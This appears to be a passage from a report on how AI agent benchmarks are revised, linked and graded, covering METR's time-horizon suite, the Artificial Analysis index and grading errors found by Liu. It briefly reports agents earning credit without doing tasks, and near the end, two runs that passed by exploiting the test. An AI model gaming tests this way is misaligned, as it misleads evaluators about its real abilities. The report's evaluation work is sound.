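A link also provides little information about agents far beyond the range of the anchors. If the hardest anchor has a difficulty of 1, agents with abilities of 5 and 6 would fail it 1.8% and 0.7% of the time. A slightly unreliable grader could hide that difference. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation therefore generates new items for models outside the range of its anchors. At the other extreme, Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks that nearly every model fails, because almost all the scores lie on the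 flat, lower part of the curve.

The shape of the curve matters most at these extremes. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-shaped curve. Neither fits clearly better, but if an agent scores 99% on a benchmark, the S-shaped curve could put its ability far above the benchmark's difficulty, while the straight line could put it only moderately above.

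Errors also add up when each version is linked only to the one before it. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.1, the standard error after nine links is 0.1 × √9 = 0.3. Leaks are worse because they push every link in the same direction. If leaks make each link overstate ability by 0.1, nine links overstate it by 0.9, and a true success rate of 50% becomes a predicted 71%.

Linking each version directly to a fixed reference, as Jewsbury and colleagues do, avoids this accumulation, but later versions then depend on the anchors that have been in use the longest. An evaluator could instead store a few old agents with their scaffolds and run them on every new version. That works until the old agents fail nearly all the new tasks, so the evaluator has to add stronger agents while the older ones still solve some.

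## What happened when public agent tests were revised

When METR released version 1.1 of its time-horizon suite in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured on version 1.0, so readers can see how the revision affected scores. It left out the others because they were no longer available, would have needed major changes to the scaffold, or had been far from the frontier when they came out.

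### METR's larger suite

Version 1.1 of METR's task suite has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the description or the human time of 53. The other 102 tasks, fewer than half of the new suite, carried over unchanged. METR removed or rewrote tasks mostly because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could easily earn credit without doing the work. It also replaced its own evaluation software, Vivaria, with AISI's Inspect.

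The table shows the 50% time horizons, in minutes, of seven models with estimates on both versions.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

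Every new estimate except GPT-4 1106's lies within the model's old 95% interval, so the individual changes are mostly unsurprising. But the estimates fell for the two oldest models and rose for the five newer ones, which makes progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth in horizons from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold. The new doubling time lies within the old 95% interval (129 to 211 days), but the old one lies just outside the new interval (107 to 161 days).

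The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the new calculation instead of re-running those models.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them. The revision therefore slightly changed what was being estimated, as well as improving the measurement. The switch to new software, Inspect, seems to have mattered less. On the old tasks, it lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164, but three models that METR ran on the new tasks in both systems had nearly the same horizons in each.

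*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit from August 2026, fitted a line to the old and new horizons of seven systems on a logarithmic scale and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Multiplying every old horizon by the same number could give the new ones only if the slope were 1. With a slope of 1.206, a model whose horizon is twice as long as another's on version 1.0 has one 2.3 times as long on version 1.1, and an eightfold difference becomes about twelvefold.

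The interval only just excludes 1, and the sample has only seven systems. However, the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275 when the audit left out any one system. The calculation treats the old horizons as exact, but random errors in them would normally make the estimated slope too small.

### Few long tasks and sensitive curves

The revision increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of them, one fewer than before, and relied on estimates for the rest. None of the tasks took more than 30 hours.

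New models soon reached this limit. Just over a month after the release, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also calls the suite nearly saturated.

When an agent solves most of the tasks, its horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR demonstrated this in March 2026 by treating Opus 4.6 as if it had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved its record. In the real record, a few failures on very easy tasks make the curve flatter. A flatter curve also predicts more success on very long tasks, where there are no results to check the prediction against.

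The same month, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalized steep curves and so made all the curves slightly too flat. Removing the penalty shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less, so the mistake had also distorted comparisons between old and new models. METR then tried other reasonable choices.

| Choice | Effect on the 50% horizon |
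|---|---|
| Other curves or fitting methods | Up to 35% shorter for recent models |
| Leaving out the public tasks | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
| Counting no task as longer than eight hours | 10% to 15% shorter for recent models |
| Adjusting for errors in human times | Perhaps 30% shorter for the best models, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |

These effects overlap, so they can't be added up. The 40% drop comes almost entirely from a few public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. A leak could explain this, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong at tasks of this kind. METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

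METR still considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty. Most of the alternative results stayed within the published intervals, but those intervals are so wide that two careful analysts could report horizons of 7 and 12 hours for the same model from the same runs.

METR revised its measurements again in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. The longer tasks address the shortage at the top of the scale, but they also change the mix of tasks again.

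### The Artificial Analysis index

An index made up of several benchmarks can change even more, because its publisher can replace whole benchmarks. When the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index moved from version 4.0 (January 2026) to version 4.1, Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from about 61 to 56 and GPT-5.5 from about 60 to 55, though neither model had become worse. A new model that scored 58 on version 4.1 would have been ahead of both, but would have looked weaker to anyone comparing it with their version 4.0 scores.

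A modest revision can cause a drop of this size. If a harder test replaces one that carries 15% of the weight, and a model's score on that part falls from 80% to 50%, its index drops by 4.5 points.

Both models lost about five points, but their scores were nearly equal, so we can't tell from them whether weaker models lost five points too. Adding five points to every score on version 4.1 may therefore be wrong for weaker models. METR's revision lowered some time horizons and raised others, and a comparison of only o3 and Claude Opus 4 would have missed this.

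By late November 2026, the index had reached version 5.0.1. Artificial Analysis gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories.

| Category | Test | Weight | Tasks or questions | Attempts at each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 1.1 | 15% | 91 | 1 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 1 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 |
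| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 | 3 |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 | 5 |
| General | AA-Omniscience 1.1 | 15% | 3,000 | 1 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 1 |

AutomationBench-AA uses private tasks, while GDP.pdf and HLE-Diamond, which together have 15% of the weight, are public. Private tasks are less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders can't check them for faults.

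The firm also runs more than a dozen tests that don't count towards the index, including its version of GDPval. It runs all 70 CritPt problems but counts only the 40 hard ones. This probably helps the index separate the best models, but it also means the index's CritPt score can't be compared with results on the full set.

AA-Briefcase shows how a score can change without any change to the tasks. Models work through simulated business projects that last several weeks, and part of the grading compares two models' work on the same task. The firm turns the results into *Elo ratings*, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. Version 1.1 changed only the statistical model used to calculate the ratings. The ratings shifted, although the firm says the order of the models largely stayed the same.

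To enter the index, a rating has to become a number between 0 and 1:

(rating − 500) / 2,000

Converted ratings below 0 count as 0, and those above 1 count as 1. A rating of 1,000, which the firm assigns to GPT-5.5 at medium effort, becomes 0.25. Another 100 rating points add 0.05, or 0.75 points on the whole index. The firm freezes a model's rating when it adds the model, so adding new models doesn't change old scores, whereas it can in the Epoch Capabilities Index. But models added months apart have ratings based on different sets of opponents.

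The graders are language models too. Three share the rubric checks, and another three judge the comparisons between models. The firm always assigns a given rubric check to the same grader, so results on that check stay comparable until the grader is replaced. A newer model could shift scores, as it did in the essay-grading study in the previous section.

Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the index has limitations and may not suit every use, but is confident that it is more useful for comparing language models than any other metric. Its best argument is that it tests all models under the same conditions, with consistent prompts and settings, while scores that developers report themselves often lack this consistency. The index is a reasonable way to choose a shortlist if all the scores come from the same version of the index. Someone could test whether it is the most useful metric by comparing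 how well rival indexes predict results on other work.

### The same tasks with faulty grading

The software that runs and grades a test can also change scores or make them wrong. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, rechecked published results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and tau2-bench without running any agents. All the errors Liu found produced plausible numbers, and none stopped the program with an error message.

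The most striking case is tau-bench Airline, where agents change flight reservations for simulated customers. The Princeton leaderboard ran nine models both in Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for this benchmark, and in its own general-purpose scaffold. On the 41 tasks that require looking up or changing a reservation record, the general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower. A reader could easily conclude from this gap that general agents do much worse than specialized ones on specialized work.

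The grader scored 98% of the Tool-Calling conversations but only 51% of those in the general scaffold. It runs only when a conversation formally ends, either because the agent calls a tool that ends it or because the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The general scaffold often sent a closing message and exited before the customer could reply, and the software then recorded a failure.

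Liu replayed the saved actions and graded the missing conversations by the benchmark's own rule. The general scaffold's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, level with Tool-Calling. It had scored lower than Tool-Calling for eight of the nine models and still did for seven, mostly by smaller margins. The 27 runs in the two scaffolds form 351 pairs, and 48 of those pairs changed order.

Much of the gain comes from a lenient rule. On tasks that only require looking something up, the benchmark passes any agent that leaves the records unchanged, even one that does nothing. On tasks that require a change to the records, the success rate rose only from 28% to 33%. Each of the 23 newly passed conversations contains the required change, so those successes are real. The tie therefore shows only that the two scaffolds score alike under this rule, not that they serve customers equally well.

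Hardy and colleagues, discussed earlier, used the same leaderboard to estimate how much models' results depend on the scaffold. If their data include the skipped conversations, part of the apparent interaction between model and scaffold on tau-bench Airline may come from the grader.

### Costs and records

The leaderboard's costs contain another error. Its software records each call to a model twice, once in a wrapper program and once in the provider's own code, and for many runs it added both costs. Of the 134 runs with records, 70 showed exactly twice the real cost and 46 showed the correct cost. The leaderboard lists one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, but it cost $74.99.

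The error depends on the scaffold and the provider, so it distorts cost comparisons between agents and can make one look twice as expensive as another that costs the same. Evaluators who use this leaderboard's figures to estimate the cost of a full test, or the savings from a shorter one, should check those figures for the error.

The saved records also mix the agent's actions with the grader's. The grader finds the correct final state by carrying out the reference solution in the same environment, which adds those steps to the agent's list of actions. Liu found such steps in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but the list showed the complete solution. Predictions of scores from how agents work, such as Johnson and Helm's, would be based partly on the grader's actions if the records behind them had the same fault.

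### Grading old runs again

Benchmark builders sometimes apply a new grader to saved runs to keep old results comparable. Liu tested this on tau2-bench.

| Tasks | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Corrected grading code | 4 of 136 pairs changed order, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
| Airline | New criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | 77 of 800 results changed, and scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points |
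| Telecom | A faulty check rebuilt the wrong environment | Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The banking change was a legitimate correction. The builders warned that scores from before and after the change were not comparable, and they published both sets. They listed the airline changes without such a warning.

The telecom error happened because the re-grading program identifies one type of run by the agent's name. In four files that name was slightly different, so the program rebuilt their environment without the customer's tools. The replayed actions that needed those tools then had no effect. The program printed warnings about individual actions but still produced a score.

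Liu proposes these checks:

- Report the share of runs that reached the grader.
- Count the cost of each model call once, and publish the ratio between the total over all levels and the total over the top level. A ratio of exactly 2 points to double counting.
- Label each recorded action with whoever took it: the agent, the simulated user or the grader.
- State the version of the grader and the tasks behind every score, and publish what changes when old runs are graded again.
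- Include a list of known errors with the downloadable records, because people who copy the data may never see a notice on a website.

The first check alone would have prevented the wrong conclusion about the general scaffold. The published success rate was 30%, but 49% of runs were ungraded, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 79%.

The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed all three of their errors within five weeks and added warnings. As of 3 November 2026, they had not recalculated the costs or corrected the saved records, and the fix for the telecom error was still waiting for approval. Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are, but Liu expects more of them because other benchmarks use the same kinds of components. Liu's audit also had an error. Its first version missed 73 conversations that the grader had scored, and Liu later published a correction.

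### Keeping the tasks and grading more finely

Many revisions happen because a test no longer separates the best agents, and they leave few results comparable over time. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined 57 reports that seven AI developers published with their leading models. Only a third of the agent results used the same benchmark, version, tasks and scaffold as the developer's previous report.

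Dong and colleagues argue that the old tasks can often still separate agents if the grader records more than pass or fail. Their main example is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which a better solution earns a higher score. If matching the median human contestant counts as a pass, five models pass 39 of the 40 contests, and the test can't separate any of the top ten. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, and the official score, which gives them extra credit for this, divides the top ten into three distinguishable groups.

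The proposed score places each result between a baseline and a reference solution:

score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

J is the measured quantity, such as running time. The baseline scores 0 and the reference scores 1. Scores below 0 count as 0 and those above 3 count as 3, so no single task can dominate the average. A run that fails the basic check for a valid solution gets 0.

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds and the reference solution cuts that to 25. An agent that cuts it to 50 seconds scores 0.5, because it halved the time once and the reference halved it twice. An agent that cuts it to 12.5 seconds halved the time three times, so it scores 1.5. With a pass mark of 25 seconds, the first agent would fail, and the second would get the same result as an agent that only matched the reference.

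Raising a test's pass mark is a poor substitute for revising the test. Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches on 46 models released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later.

| Scoring rule | Groups among the earlier top ten | Groups among the later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Match the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
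| Graded score | 2 | 3 | 0% |

The higher mark separates some of the new models but gives most of the old ones no score, so it can't be used to compare the two generations. The graded score works for both. With only 40 tasks, it is safer to say that the graded score separates the new models into at least two groups than into exactly three.

The baseline and reference are dated and stay fixed, so evaluators can score old and new agents on one scale. If running times depend on the computer, evaluators measure the baseline and reference again on the new machine and use only the ratios. When harder tasks become necessary, evaluators can re-run a few old agents on them to link the old and new scores. In a test on two halves of ALE-Bench, re-running three reference agents came within one to three points of the accuracy of re-running every old model.

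### Where graded credit doesn't help

Most agent tasks have no such quantity to measure. Dong and colleagues found one in only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. They found none in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from tau2-bench, although with samples this small the true share could be as high as 10% to 15%. A booking is either correct or it isn't, and a buyer learns little about an agent's ability from how quickly it makes a correct one. Expert-graded work like that in GDPval varies in quality, but there is no simple way to measure the differences.

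On SWE-bench Verified, where the top ten agents are too close to separate, better tests and more data would help more. Stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's accepted repairs and reverse the order of 8 of the 18 pairs of neighbouring agents in the ranking that had different scores. Removing the same share of successes at random reverses about as many pairs, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise.

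Giving agents extra credit for beating the reference also adds little when few of them do. Only 3.7% of the runs on METR's tasks beat the human reference. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the usual pass mark divides the top ten agents into four groups, while the graded score divides them into only three.

Old runs can be rescored only if someone saved the measured quantity. The published records for Terminal-Bench 2.0 contain it for four tasks, so Dong and colleagues had to run 13 tasks again with four models. Three of the models passed every run of one task, which involved optimizing an investment portfolio, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times faster, while the other two made it 1.3 times faster. The evidence for an overall ranking was much weaker. Scoring by the measured quantity separated one pair of models that had tied on pass or fail, but not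 when the comparison included only successful runs.

A graded average can also rank the wrong agent higher for a particular buyer. An agent that scores 3 on one task and 0 on another averages 1.5, while an agent that matches the reference on both averages 1. The second agent is the better choice for anyone who needs both tasks done. Dong and colleagues therefore report the share of valid solutions first and the graded score second, and they report cost separately.

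Finer grading also gives agents more to gain from cheating. Two runs in the new experiment passed by exploiting the test instead of doing the task, and both had unusually good measurements. If a task has leaked, an agent that has memorized an excellent solution gets more credit than it would for a simple pass, so a suite with leaked tasks still needs new tasks.
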